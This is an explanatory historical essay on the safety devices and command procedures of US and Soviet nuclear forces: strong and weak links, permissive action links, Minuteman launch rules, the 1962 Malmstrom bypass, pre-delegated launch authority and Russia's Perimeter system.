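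One-point safety does not prevent the explosive from scattering plutonium. When a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in two of its four bombs detonated when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but the detonations scattered plutonium, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the sea ice.

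### Strong links and weak links

The crashes in Spain and Greenland prompted Sandia to stop relying on predictions of how ordinary parts would behave in an accident. Its engineers began enclosing the parts essential for detonation in an exclusion zone, behind a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. Plummer and Greenwood note that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless. The barrier therefore needs a gate that opens for an authorised firing and almost nothing else.

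A strong link is a rugged mechanical gate that lets energy through only after receiving a distinctive signal. The signal is a pattern of two kinds of pulses, often 24 in all. About 16.8 million patterns of that length are possible, and designers choose one that natural sources are very unlikely to imitate. A fallen power line can supply plenty of voltage, but it is unlikely to supply the right pattern. Most strong links allow only one attempt, and a wrong sequence locks the mechanism. Unlike a password, the pattern need not be secret, because it is meant to guard against accidents rather than keep people out.

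Weapons typically have two different types of strong link in series, so that a single fault is less likely to defeat both. In one early pair, the first link responded to a signal of human intent and the second to signs that the weapon was on its proper trajectory. A fall like the one at Goldsboro might produce the same signs, but it would not supply the signal of intent.

A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early under heat or other stress. The weak link is often a capacitor that stores the electrical energy for the detonators and contains materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the strong link and the weak link to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. Engineers do not have to predict how hot the fire will get, as long as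 the weak link always fails first. That is easier to ensure if the two links sit close together, so that they heat up together. In the first generation, they were not always placed this way.

The new devices spread slowly. Strong links entered production in the 1970s. According to the Archive, a safety review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the existing weapons were in some kinds of accident. Sandia then identified four types that needed urgent attention. The Department of Defense accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types still caused concern years later. When Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998, the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links of this kind. The 1968 limits applied to new designs, so weapons already on alert did not necessarily meet them.

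### Locks for weapons on allied soil

The permissive action link grew out of a safety device. Around 1960, Sandia was looking for a way to protect nuclear demolition charges. Missile warheads could carry sensors that detected the acceleration of a launch, but soldiers put demolition charges in place by hand, so there was no comparably distinctive event to detect. Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented a switch that closed on a coded series of pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew learned of the switch at a briefing. After touring NATO bases with members of Congress that December and meeting the lone guard in West Germany, he saw that it could also control who could use a weapon.

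The military services were wary. Some of the studies that followed in 1961 favoured no lock at all, on the grounds that physical security was enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Stevens calls the change a subtle but critical reflection of the dispute between civilian and military interests.

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy committed the government to obtaining suitable locking devices for all current and future nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether US or allied forces would deliver them (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks. The order did not cover missiles based in the United States. The following March, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme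 the highest national priority.

In a memo to Kennedy, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, from the technically easiest to the hardest. It could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would help decisively against a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not make a seized weapon completely useless. Kennedy chose the broadest of five programmes, which would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The narrowest, covering only Jupiter missiles and allied aircraft on quick alert, would have cost about $3 million.

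As a stopgap, some bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells relied on mechanical combination locks or on arming plugs kept in special safes. Other bombs and the longer-range missiles got electromechanical switches that needed a numerical code. Later models let aircrews enter the code from the cockpit, used longer codes and limited the number of attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, someone guessing at random would have a one-in-100,000 chance of opening it. Some of the newest locks can also disable the weapon. In 1974, however, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that a variety of tactical weapons still had no permissive action link (PAL).

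All these locks separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. Someone who holds a complete weapon and knows how to operate it also needs a code, which someone else can keep hundreds of miles away. The United States could therefore put bombs on allied aircraft without giving allied pilots the power to use them. The degree of separation depends on who holds the code. Wiesner noted that commanders could keep it at any level, or release it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. The lock would then still stop the pilot or a thief, but not the custodian.

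### Resistance from the services

The services worried that the same separation could leave a crew with a valid order and a working weapon unable to fire. They had some reason to worry, since the batteries and chargers for the first PALs developed reliability problems in Europe. Stevens also recalls hostility towards Walske over the locks, especially from an Air Force lieutenant colonel in West Germany.

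The Navy was the last service to adopt controls that need a code from outside, in 1996 or 1997. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, so such a lock could easily prevent an authorised launch. A submarine is also much harder for an outsider to seize than a bomb on an airfield. These are good reasons to value a lock less on a submarine, but they do not address unauthorised use by the crew. The launch order now comes with the combination to a safe holding a key needed for launch, and nobody aboard has the combination beforehand.

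The best-known dispute concerns the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials postponed a decision on locking the missile until they had a feasibility report. Blair, who had served on Minuteman crews in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros and that the checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. McNamara had believed that the locks were installed and essential to central control, and he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to hear this. In Blair's account, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order.

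The Air Force later told Congress that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A manual in force in June 1973 set the code switches to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering another code before unlocking the missiles. By March 1978, a new checklist required crews to insert an unlock code. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the change removed the enabling code from the launch centre, so crews would receive it only as part of a launch order.

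The documents strongly support Blair on the main point. The official history would make little sense if crews had already depended on a code from outside. The Air Force's sentence might be literally true if it means that no crew ever enabled a missile for a real attack, but Blair's claim was about what would have happened if a crew had tried. Whether the code was all zeros matters little, because any code kept in the launch centre would have given the crew the means to unlock the missiles.

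Blair's explanations of why the lock became real in 1977 differ in emphasis. The 2004 column stresses the danger of terrorists seizing a launch centre, which Blair had been pressing the Air Force about. According to the official history, Strategic Air Command wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This would save on crews but weaken the two-person rule, and the outside code made up for that. Air Force Global Strike Command now says codes from outside are needed both to enable and to launch the missile.

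### What the devices cost the always requirement

The devices differ greatly in how much they increase the chance of a failed release.

| Device | Protects against | Cost to the always requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Removable capsule | Nuclear explosion before assembly | High, because assembly takes time and does not suit missiles |
| One-point safety | Nuclear yield when the explosive detonates at one point | Very low, because it needs no signal or action |
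| Strong link | Stray electrical energy | Low, if the aircraft or missile can send the signal |
| Weak link | Fire or other damage that defeats the strong links | Low, because it disables weapons that are already badly damaged |
| PAL with the code held by the local custodian | Thieves and allied crews | Low |
| PAL with the code held by higher command | The same people, and the custodian | Low if the code comes with the order, otherwise potentially high |
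| Limited attempts | Guessing | Low for random mistakes, high if the crew has the wrong code |

Safety devices reduce a weapon's reliability only slightly, mainly because they act when nobody should be firing it or after an accident has already made it unreliable. Walske's letter defined abnormal environments as those in which the military did not expect the weapon to remain fully reliable. Strong links, however, add parts that must work in war. If a weapon had two and each failed once in 1,000 uses, together they would cause about 0.2 per cent of valid release orders to fail. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes the aim as greater safety without compromising reliability, and Plummer and Greenwood report that second-generation designs were simplified partly to make the links more reliable.

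Old equipment can make a strong link hard to use. Stevens describes a model of the B61 bomb carried by F-4 fighters on alert in Europe. The aircraft could not send the distinctive signal in flight, so either the ground crew had to send it in advance or the Air Force had to bypass the device. The Air Force chose the bypass, which left the bombs on alert without one of their two safety devices. Stevens objected. He wanted crews to wait and send the signal when they entered the PAL code.

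A PAL makes a weapon less reliable mainly because the code may not reach the crew. Wiesner thought the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable themselves, but warned that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive. Suppose a crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. If the order contains the code, the lock changes this very little, because a crew that hears nothing is not supposed to fire anyway. If the code comes separately, over a channel that works 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 81 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts creates a similar risk, because a crew can recover from a typing error, but every attempt will fail if it has the wrong code.

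Better code management can reduce these burdens. MilitarySpot reports that Minuteman crews can now send new codes to their missiles from the launch centre, so maintenance teams no longer have to visit each silo.

Locks create the most difficulty when a state wants its forces to be able to fire after losing contact with their leaders. Pre-delegating launch authority to a commander is of little use unless the commander also has the codes, but the lock no longer restrains a commander who has them.

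## Orders, codes and crews in Cold War forces

Locks could not restrain people who had the codes, and some weapons had no locks, so the United States also relied on procedures and on the crews who followed them. Don Clawson, who flew B-52s, later said he was amazed at the "total reliance" on bomber crews' integrity, because no electronic interlock stopped them from arming and dropping their bombs. The National Security Archive quotes him alongside a more reassuring Air Force film. In Reason's *Dr. Strangelaunch*, a former commander of a Minuteman crew writes that safety also depended mainly on the missile crews between 1966 and 1970. The Air Force therefore needed people who would fire without hesitation on a valid order and do nothing without one.

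### From the president to the launch crew

A launch order starts with the US president, who can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, if warning systems report an attack, the president holds an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. The president can then choose from a book of prepared war plans, reportedly kept in a case that a military aide carries. Having plans ready serves the always requirement, because a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes and the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness".

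The president must next prove his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon, using codes on a card known as the "biscuit". This step serves the never requirement by keeping out impostors.

Military headquarters then send the order to the forces as a message in a fixed format. According to University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), the two officers in a Minuteman crew copied a spoken message onto a template for that type of message, and every part had to be complete and valid. If a part was missing or garbled, they could ask for a repeat or get it from another launch centre. The format served the "never" requirement by stopping crews from acting on a fragment, and the "always" requirement by helping them repair a damaged order.

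The officers authenticated the message by comparing parts of it with codes they already held. A launch order required a one-time code from a sealed container, and nobody was allowed to see that code before an order arrived. If a container was damaged, its code immediately became invalid and the crew switched to a replacement. Sealing the codes served the "never" requirement, because without them neither an outsider nor a crew member could forge a convincing order.

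Crews had a saying that if the cook brought a launch message down with lunch, and it was complete and authentic, they would act on it. In practice the messages came over approved channels, but the saying reflects a choice to accept a message because it was authentic, however it arrived. This helped meet the "always" requirement, because an enemy who wanted to stop the order would have had to block every route to the crew. It also meant that the crew could judge only whether the message was genuine, not the reasons behind it.

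The next steps applied the two-person rule. The launch keys lay in a small red safe with two combination locks, one belonging to each officer, so neither could open it alone. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the officers took a key each, strapped themselves into their chairs and read the codes aloud to each other. They then had to turn their keys at the same time, at switches 12 feet apart. To launch, the missiles also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Once it arrived, explosive gas generators would push the 80-ton doors off the silos. The crew's work would have taken less than five minutes.

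### Launch centres that checked one another

The first Minuteman squadrons had 50 missiles and five underground launch centres. Each centre looked after ten missiles, but its launch commands travelled through buried cables to all 50. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a study of the missile's safety by a group of scientists and officials, describes how the centres could confirm or inhibit one another's commands:

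| Commands from the launch centres | Result |
|---|---|
| Two centres command a launch | The countdown starts |
| One centre commands a launch and no other centre responds | The missiles can launch after six hours |
| One centre commands a launch and another inhibits it | The missiles hold |
| A further centre then commands a launch | The countdown starts despite the inhibit |

The inhibit command serves the "never" side of the dilemma, because it lets one crew stop another that has made a mistake or turned disloyal. But a disloyal crew could also use it to block a valid order, so the designers let a second launch command override it. An appendix to the report connects this compromise with "the classical dilemma of command".

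Requiring two of the five centres to act makes both errors rarer, as the two-of-three rule did for officers. If the crews err independently, each at the rates worked out earlier for two officers who must both act, release fails for fewer than one valid order in a million and happens wrongly on about one false occasion in 100 billion.

An attack could destroy four of the centres, however, and leave the fifth waiting for ever for a second vote. The six-hour timer prevented this by letting a single vote take effect after the delay, which gave any other surviving crews time to inhibit a launch they had not expected. If nobody did so, that was some evidence that the other centres had been destroyed. Under one proposed redesign, the surviving centre would have queried the others for their status, and if none replied, the missiles would have accepted its command without the long delay.

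The committee found a fault in the inhibit command. After one crew had ordered a launch and another had inhibited it, the missiles stayed primed, and a single command from a different centre would fire them. Somebody had to visit each silo to return them to normal, and some crews might not know the missiles were still primed. The committee expected officers to be "quite trigger happy" at such a moment. It wanted the missiles to reset themselves after a short delay.

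The committee also doubted that crews would err independently, though its only evidence was an analogy with aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers, which tend to come in spurts. It suggested that two people were too few when 50 missiles could be launched at once, and it wanted a wall between the two officers in each centre so that neither could coerce the other.

The committee considered posting someone beside every silo to connect the firing circuit by hand, which the Air Force estimated would double the missile's operating cost over five years. It settled instead for a separate enabling switch in the launch centres. This was cheaper but put the extra safeguard in the same room as the people it was meant to restrain. The committee also acknowledged the "unsafety" of a system that is too safe, since a country could eliminate the risk of accidental launch by having no missiles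 at all.

### Bombers that turned back

Bombers, unlike missiles, could turn back after launch. In March 1958 the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff explained the "Fail Safe" procedure to the Joint Chiefs. Before take-off, crews learned the point on their route where they had to turn for home unless they had received the "go" word. In a defence emergency, Strategic Air Command was to launch its alert bombers automatically. He pointed out that the forthcoming warning radars would probably pick up false targets at first, and that nobody would want to launch missiles on such evidence.

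The procedure separated the decision to launch from the decision to attack, which are a single decision with missiles. A general could send the bombers up on a doubtful warning and wait for better information before deciding whether to attack.

Under the fail-safe default, bombers turned back unless they received the "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft, so about five bombers in every 100 would have turned back even if the president had ordered war. The Air Force expected better radios to bring the figure close to 100 per cent, but an enemy who could jam them would have lowered it again.

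*The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, published in Time the same year, describes further checks. A crew that received an order to proceed had to check it with its base, cross-check the message and the radio frequency to guard against a decoy, and then wait for another confirmation. Headquarters could recall the aircraft until it dropped its bombs. Crews taking off did not know whether they were on an exercise. Time reported that no bomber sent up in an emergency because of unidentified radar signals had ever reached its turning point.

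From September to December 1958, B-52 crews from Loring Air Force Base in Maine tried a more demanding version, in which some armed aircraft were in the air at all times. According to the National Security Archive, headquarters sent them frequent routine messages that needed no answer, and a different form of the same message would have committed them to combat. Because the routine messages showed that the radio worked, a crew that had not received a "go" order could be more confident that none had been sent.

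The chief of staff's promise that early take-off would carry not "the slightest risk" if the warning proved false held only for the risk that a crew would attack without an order. Armed aircraft could also crash, as they did at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. Soviet radar operators could see the bombers coming but not where they planned to turn round, and might take them for an attack. The United States sometimes wanted the bombers to be seen. According to Time, it put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would show up on Soviet screens.

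### Readiness and drill

Much of Strategic Air Command's organisation existed to make sure that someone would be able to carry out a valid order. According to an official history from Air Force Global Strike Command, the goal was to keep one-third of aircraft on ground alert at all times, with weapons loaded and crews ready for immediate take-off. From February 1961 an airborne command post was always flying, in case an attack destroyed the headquarters in Nebraska.

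Missile crews had several ways of hearing from their commanders. The oldest was a one-way voice system on leased telephone lines, which automatic equipment tested every three seconds. Each crew pressed a button to confirm that it had heard a message, and a light or display at headquarters showed which crews had not. The Air Force added a computer network in 1965 and low-frequency radio, with antennas built to survive a nearby blast, in 1971. Satellite links came later. The American network now has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

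Some aircraft could also launch the missiles. Normally they could do so only if the crews on the ground allowed it, but a silo that lost contact with its launch centres would accept commands from the air by default. This stopped short of fail-deadly, because people in the aircraft still had to send the command.

Training was meant to remove hesitation. New officers completed 25 to 30 simulator sessions before they reached their bases, and were then tested on their knowledge of war orders at least monthly. University of Arkansas Press says their actions had to be "automatic and without any margin for error". A joke in the command held that to err is human but "to forgive is not SAC policy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century*.

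The same drill also trained crews in restraint. At every change of shift, the arriving crew examined tamper-evident seals on the launch switches, and every day the officers tested the inhibit command with its real code to make sure they could stop a launch. Still, a crew that reacts automatically is unlikely to catch a valid order given by mistake. The system left that task to people higher up, who had minutes to do it.

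### Screening the people

The Personnel Reliability Program applied negative control to people. It required certification for everyone who controlled nuclear weapons or worked directly on them. Investigators checked a candidate's past for signs of instability or dishonesty, the candidate's medical records were reviewed, and a commander interviewed the candidate before granting certification.

An officer's certification could lapse at any time. A death in the family, bad debts or a medicine that caused drowsiness could take an officer off duty until the problem passed. Clinics stamped the medical files of crew members and their families so that doctors would report such problems. Officers also had to report on themselves and watch one another. A temporary suspension was not supposed to count against anyone, which was sensible, because people who expect punishment hide their problems. Commanders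 who ran the programme badly could lose their jobs.

Screening modestly weakens "always" because it makes some crews unavailable, but it also makes it less likely that one unstable person will reach a launch key. It does little about the strain of the job. The U.S. Air Force committee observed that Minuteman duty required professional officers to turn a switch on command, in a post where "the well done job is doing nothing", and that nobody knew how people would behave after long periods of it. Strategic Air Command responded to the boredom by opening a graduate school for missile crews in November 1962, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Wing I and 564 SMS Malmstrom AFB, MT, Chronology 1959-2014* (2016). Screening also cannot help when a commander is the one pressing crews to bypass a safeguard.

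### Malmstrom in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was receiving the first Minuteman missiles. Hallsell (2021), the historian of the base's missile wing, recounts the events in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*. After President Kennedy's television address on 22 October, General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find out whether the first ten missiles could go on alert and to find a way to launch them.

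A prompt launch needed commands from two launch centres, and the wing had only one. Andrus's airmen took the critical part of a second centre's launch equipment and wired it into the first. Two crews in the same room could then turn four keys together, and the missiles would respond as if the commands had come from two separate centres. The first missile went on alert at 3.07 p.m. on 27 October, and the other nine followed within five days. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, adds that the wing had accepted the missiles before Boeing's technicians finished testing them.

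Four keys were safer split between two centres than held in one room. The second centre put the second pair of officers miles away, where the first pair could not threaten them and they were not caught up in the same panic. They could also send an inhibit command from there. With only one centre operating, nobody outside the room could send that command. The U.S. Air Force committee had foreseen the problem a year earlier. It called the period before a squadron's first 50 missiles were all active "extremely dangerous", because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet be in effect, and asked for extra caution.

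The Air Force did take some precautions. Its engineers checked whether the missiles could launch by accident, and technicians then closed the heavy silo lids, disconnected the charges that would blow them open and set a safety switch in each silo to "safe". A missile that ignited by accident would have exploded underground. If a real order came, maintenance crews would have to reconnect the charges and drive away as fast as they could. So the wing gave up one safeguard and added another, losing some of the speed it had just gained. The University of Arkansas Press chronology describes the result as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert", and Strategic Air Command did not declare the missiles operational until 11 December. Andrus later admitted that the men had been nervous, because being 99 per cent sure of avoiding an accidental launch is not good enough when the result could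 be a world war.

Sagan found evidence of the episode in the archives while writing *The Limits of Safety*, and gave a harsher account of it. Connor reported his findings in *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* before the book came out. In this version, officers at Malmstrom "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them independently, and somebody altered the evidence during a later investigation so that higher authorities would not find out.

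The two accounts agree that the airmen bypassed a safeguard but differ over who initiated it. Hallsell's version, in which the request came from Power, is easier to believe on this point, because a colonel is unlikely to have rewired the country's newest missile unprompted while his superiors were asking for it on alert. His version does not rule out the alleged cover-up. Andrus's crews still needed a valid order before they were allowed to fire, but the bypass left little to stop them from firing without one.

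Kennedy does not decide to give up the second launch centre in either account. He wanted the forces ready, and on 24 October two Air Force commands agreed between themselves that Strategic Air Command would take over unfinished missile sites at a high level of alert. A general issued an instruction to meet the wish for readiness, a colonel turned it into a specific task, and airmen carried out the task with a piece of wiring. These steps changed the balance between "always" and "never" without any civilian having weighed one against the other.

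Sagan found other cases in the same weeks. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten missiles intended for test flights. The tenth, an Atlas, kept its test payload, and its crew launched it over the Pacific during the crisis because the test was already scheduled. According to Connor, Sagan objected that nobody had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. Arms Control Wonk (2010) reproduces part of Sagan's account of the launch. There was also a false warning on 28 October, after an operator fed a test tape into a radar system.

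None of these events alone came close to causing a launch against the Soviet Union. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that only one or two things went wrong in most nuclear incidents, while a launch would require several failures together. But each failure removes a layer of protection, and people are more likely to weaken the remaining layers in the confusion of a crisis.

### Did discipline keep the force safe?

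Sagan explains such episodes by two features of large organisations, limited rationality and conflicting interests. People cannot think through every consequence, so they follow routines, and they may keep following them after circumstances have changed. The Atlas launch fits this well. Units also have schedules to meet and reputations to protect, and these can matter more to them than safety. If records at Malmstrom were altered, these pressures are the obvious reason.

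The Fletcher committee had already met both problems in peacetime. About 1,000 wires ran from each launch centre into the squadron's network, and the committee thought the ways it could fail were almost impossible to analyse. The chance that engineers had overlooked the worst one was probably much higher than the tiny failure rates they had calculated. The division building the missile was mostly cooperative, but it had a timetable to keep and was reluctant to recommend changes. The committee believed all the proposed safety features could have gone into the design two or three years earlier.

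Scholars of high reliability would instead point out that Strategic Air Command had, to an unusual degree, the backups and constant training they recommend, as well as a strong common culture. Even at Malmstrom, during a crisis, engineers checked for accidental launch and technicians disconnected the silo lids. No crew anywhere launched without authority during the Cold War.

The strength of this reply depends partly on whether the organisation learned from its mistakes, as a highly reliable one should. A command that is proud of not forgiving errors gives people a reason to hide them, and nobody can learn from altered evidence. However, the Air Force did commission the Fletcher study before anything had gone badly wrong.

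The reply also treats discipline as a protection, but much of the discipline in these forces consisted of obeying orders. At Malmstrom, it worked against a safeguard, because skilled airmen did what their general, Andrus, wanted and got around a rule meant to prevent an unauthorised launch. Andrus was proud of them. Hallsell reports that he had become convinced that nobody had yet invented a weapon system "that professional airmen could not outsmart".

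Sagan concluded that the commands did worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he did not blame the people in them. In the passage that Milan reproduces, he adds that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations". If that is right, better crews would not have prevented the improvisation in Montana. A firm rule against putting missiles on alert before they had two working launch centres might have. Under that rule, Strategic Air Command would have had 176 missiles on alert by 3 November instead of 186.

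## Authority given in advance and automatic retaliation

Strategic Air Command's crews were supposed to do nothing without an order. If an attack killed the president or cut every line to the White House, they would be waiting for an order that nobody could send. States have dealt with this problem by authorising commanders in advance, by building equipment that can send the order after the leaders are dead, and by leaving sealed instructions. These measures serve the always requirement, but they can also let someone or something other than the leader start a nuclear war.

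### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend US territory against air attack, and he soon came to support broader ones. US policy at the time was to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons in the arsenal", according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (1957), and the president decided what to authorise in advance.

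Eisenhower's authorisation of 22 May 1957 contained guidelines, which officials at the State and Defense Departments then turned into detailed instructions. He wrote parts of the text himself. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each of them to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

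The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command were among those who received authority. They could use it only when there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor, and only in response to a major attack:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack on a major US force
- a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on foreign territory that major US forces occupied
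- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

The version for Strategic Air Command survives, with many deletions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Even after a nuclear attack on the United States, the president kept the decision to retaliate unless he and the Defense Department could not reach each other. Officers had to confirm that the attack had actually happened, using procedures the president had approved. They could retaliate only against "the enemy identified as responsible", and the authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* adds that the commander should warn his manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, so restored contact could still stop a bomber, though not a missile.

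Under these conditions, the commander could not act on silence from Washington alone, but also needed separate evidence of an attack. This made acting on silence much less likely to be a mistake.

The rules for US forces abroad were looser because they mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. In Burr's example, if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have started the nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had reservations but accepted this because he thought the Soviet leaders would not make decisions that would destroy their own country.

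### The "Furtherance" plan

In March 1964 President Johnson approved an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance", on the understanding that it was "basically the same". *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reproduces notes of a meeting that month. If commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president, power would pass to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The country had no vice president at the time, and the next person in the legal line of succession was the Speaker of the House.

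Until late 1968, the plan called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The plan applied regardless of which country had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The History News Network reports that the targets covered the entire Sino-Soviet bloc except Yugoslavia.

On 14 October 1968 the new defence secretary, Clark Clifford, recommended three changes to the instructions. Commanders would be able to respond against one country and not the other, and on a limited scale. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would fill two documents instead of one. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the existing plan, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

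The old plan shows that pre-delegation can go wrong even when officers are loyal. A commander who followed it could have destroyed a country that had attacked nobody, because its writers had not allowed for that case. Burr notes that a revision of the main nuclear war plan earlier in the 1960s had already let the president spare individual countries, including China. A commander standing in for a dead president apparently had no explicit instruction to do the same.

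It is unclear how long pre-delegation lasted. In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it, according to Feaver and Geers. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that versions of it survived until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in force. Both could be right, since the plan might have covered only some of the authority, or officials might never have carried it out. The Department of Defense has stated that nuclear use requires the president's "explicit authorization", but this doesn't rule out pre-delegation, which is a form of presidential authorisation given in advance. As of Burr's 2012 account, the public record did not show whether any such authority remained.

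### The case for and against

Feaver and Geers defend pre-delegation mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. They consider presidential succession too slow. The main remaining alternative is to let command pass automatically from the president to the defence secretary and then down through the senior officers. They doubt that civilian leaders would agree to this or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. It could also produce several "presidents" at once if officials repeatedly lost and regained contact.

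With pre-delegation, an elected president decides in advance who may act and under what conditions. These instructions replace the order the president would presumably have given, so the use of weapons remains lawful. The president can make the instructions as narrow as desired and take back control when communications return. They also cost almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive, if it could be built at all.

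The main objection to giving a commander this authority in advance is that he can make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone below him. To act after losing all contact with Washington, he must already have everything needed to issue a valid order, including the codes for any permissive action links (PALs). Disciplined launch crews would then have obeyed a disloyal general as readily as a loyal one.

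When authority is given in advance, its proper use depends on the commander's integrity and judgement. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had built up Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower's instructions allowed a strike only in response to an attack. LeMay's successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers worry that officers may feel pressure to use weapons before losing them, when civilians would rather accept the loss to avoid escalation.

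The number of commanders also matters. Feaver and Geers put it at up to seven between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. As an illustration, suppose each of the seven has an even chance of surviving a first strike, independently of the others. The chance of losing all of them is then about 0.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if only one holds authority. But if each also has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of issuing an order without good reason, the combined risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, or 1.4 per cent over 20 years.

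Taking authority back may also be harder than the argument for pre-delegation suggests, and Feaver and Geers themselves expect it to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Pre-delegation also deters a strike on the leadership only if a rival knows about it, but a rival who knows the details can look for ways to defeat it. The United States strongly favored secrecy. Its instructions did not come to public attention until the early 1980s, so in their first decades they probably did more to make retaliation possible than to deter an attack.

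### Defensive weapons

Feaver and Geers find pre-delegation easier to justify for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles that the United States once kept to shoot down Soviet bombers. A bomber stays within range only briefly, so a crew that had to wait for the president's decision would probably be unable to fire in time.

A wrongful release would also tend to do less harm. The warhead would explode mainly over the United States or Canada, so it would put less pressure on the Soviet Union to escalate than an explosion on Soviet soil would. Eisenhower seems to have reasoned similarly. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive, he considered the decision much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. Commanders therefore had more latitude in the upper atmosphere and on the high seas.

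The argument is weaker for the people living beneath the possible explosions. Canada was an ally, and a mistaken launch could have exploded a nuclear weapon above its territory. Eisenhower took a personal interest in this problem. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak and feared that allies would then restrict the use of American weapons or even try to expel American forces. In 1964 Johnson approved the release of US nuclear air-defence weapons to Canadian air forces if there was a surprise attack or the United States declared its highest state of alert.

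### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared the same kind of attack but relied more on machinery. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, backs up the ordinary command system, Kazbek. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains that the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase terminal connected to Kazbek. The missile forces may fire once they receive codes from at least two of the three. If an attack destroyed Kazbek, Perimeter would send a launch order to the surviving missiles by another route.

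Blair and Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe different parts of the process. Put together, their accounts give these steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff switches the system on by sending a message that contains part of the code for unlocking the missiles.
2. Sensors monitor radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on the country's territory.
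3. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment tests whether the link to the leadership still works.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to a small team in a protected bunker.
5. The launch order goes out by low-frequency radio, through a buried antenna, to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
6. These rockets take off and broadcast the order during a flight of about 30 minutes. Missiles that receive it can fire without any action by their own crews.

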